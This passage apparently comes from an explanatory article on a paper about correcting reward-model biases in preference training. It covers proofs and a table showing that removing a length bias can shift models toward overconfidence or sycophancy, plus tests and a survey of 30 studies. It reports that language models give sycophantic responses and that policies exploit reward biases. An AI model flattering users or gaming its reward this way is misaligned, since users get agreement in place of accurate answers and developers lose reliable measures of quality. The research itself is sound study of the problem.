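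The researchers also fixed the size of the penalty in advance instead of estimating it from a measured bias. The reward model they used already penalised wordy mathematics answers, so it may have had little bias towards length to correct. The result shows that a length penalty can do serious harm, but it does not show how often a correction of the right size would do so.

Length may be linked to sycophancy too. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts. Other users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic responses, although the penalty in the GRPO experiment did not significantly change sycophancy.

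### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that such a check can't distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if it uses the true reward of every response in the set. For any fixed β, there are four reference models for which the test set yields the same scores, but training on the corrected reward leads to a different outcome for each.

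A simplified version of the proof shows why. In this version, each feature is measured in standard deviations, the true reward is 0.4 per unit of quality, and β is 0.2. The learned reward adds a bonus of 0.405 per unit of length, which the correction removes exactly. If the features follow a normal distribution in the reference model's responses, removing the bonus changes average confidence by −0.405/0.2 times the correlation between length and confidence. It changes the true reward by −0.4 × 0.405/0.2 times the correlation between length and quality.

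| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome in the paper's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.16 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.61 | +0.16 | Contaminated success |
| −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.61 | −0.16 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.16 | Overcorrection |

These correlations belong to the reference model's responses. The test set is a separate collection, so its scores are the same in every row.

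The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective and that rewards and features are bounded on the reference model's responses. It shows that misleading cases exist, but not how common they are. It also holds the test set fixed while the reference model changes, so it doesn't cover a test set sampled from the reference model. With enough such samples, a developer could weight each response by e^(r/β) to estimate what the optimised policy would do. Under strong optimisation, this estimate is unreliable in practice because the sample would contain very few responses like the ones the policy will produce.

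The paper's outcome labels can count a perfect correction as a failure. In this example the corrected reward equals the true reward in every row, but the paper would count two of the rows as failures. True reward falls in those rows because longer responses tended to be better, and the length bonus had been pushing the policy towards them. Without the bonus, the policy stays closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 2.0 nats instead of 4.9. If the developer lowers β until the divergence is 4.9 again, the true reward is 1.25 above the reference model's average, compared with 0.96 before the correction. Developers should therefore compare the two policies at equal KL divergence as well as at equal β. The rise in confidence is also harmless here, since it only returns confidence to the reference level. The GRPO result is more worrying, because confidence and accuracy began at the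 untrained policy's level and moved away from it.

### Testing what the optimised policy writes

A second theorem in the paper shows that a developer can distinguish the four outcomes by comparing the outputs of two policies, one optimised on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The developer needs to measure the change in true reward and in every other feature that should have no value. The paper recommends using the corrected reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short reinforcement-learning run, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. It also recommends repeating the test with at least two reference models from different families, because the four outcomes differ only in the reference model.

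Developers should also report how much the correction changes the overall spread of the rewards. Halving every reward does not change the rankings, so a ranking test would not detect it, but it has the same effect on the policy as doubling β.

The paper suggests removing a feature by degrees to find out whether it had legitimate value. If partial removal improves the true reward but full removal lowers it, the full correction was too strong. If no partial removal helps, the feature probably carried information about quality.

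Whether a length bias appears to be gone also depends on whether the correlation between length and reward is measured across prompts or among responses to the same prompt. Some prompts call for longer answers, so a correlation across prompts mixes differences between questions with differences between answers, and only the latter affect the policy. The researchers re-tested a method by Huang and colleagues that fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward and subtracts it. Across all prompts in AlpacaEval, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 for the five reward models that *One Bias After Another* had tested. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer models then favoured shorter responses, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original length bias. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers fell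 by 3.6 points for one model.

The paper also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to certify success. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though two of these falls appeared only in the paper's own re-tests. Twelve reported an improvement in the policy's outputs but did not track a stated set of other features. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in the policy's true reward. This doesn't mean that the corrections failed, because the survey applies a standard that the paper itself introduces. One of the 30 is *One Bias After Another*, which shares three authors with the survey and whose improvement held for four of five reward models in the re-test.

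Passing the recommended test would rule out substitution only among the features the developer measured. The test, like early stopping, also needs a measure of quality that doesn't share the bias. Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed more errors in authoritative responses, and similar annotators might have preferred the overconfident policies in the GRPO experiment. The fall in accuracy was visible because TriviaQA has known answers.
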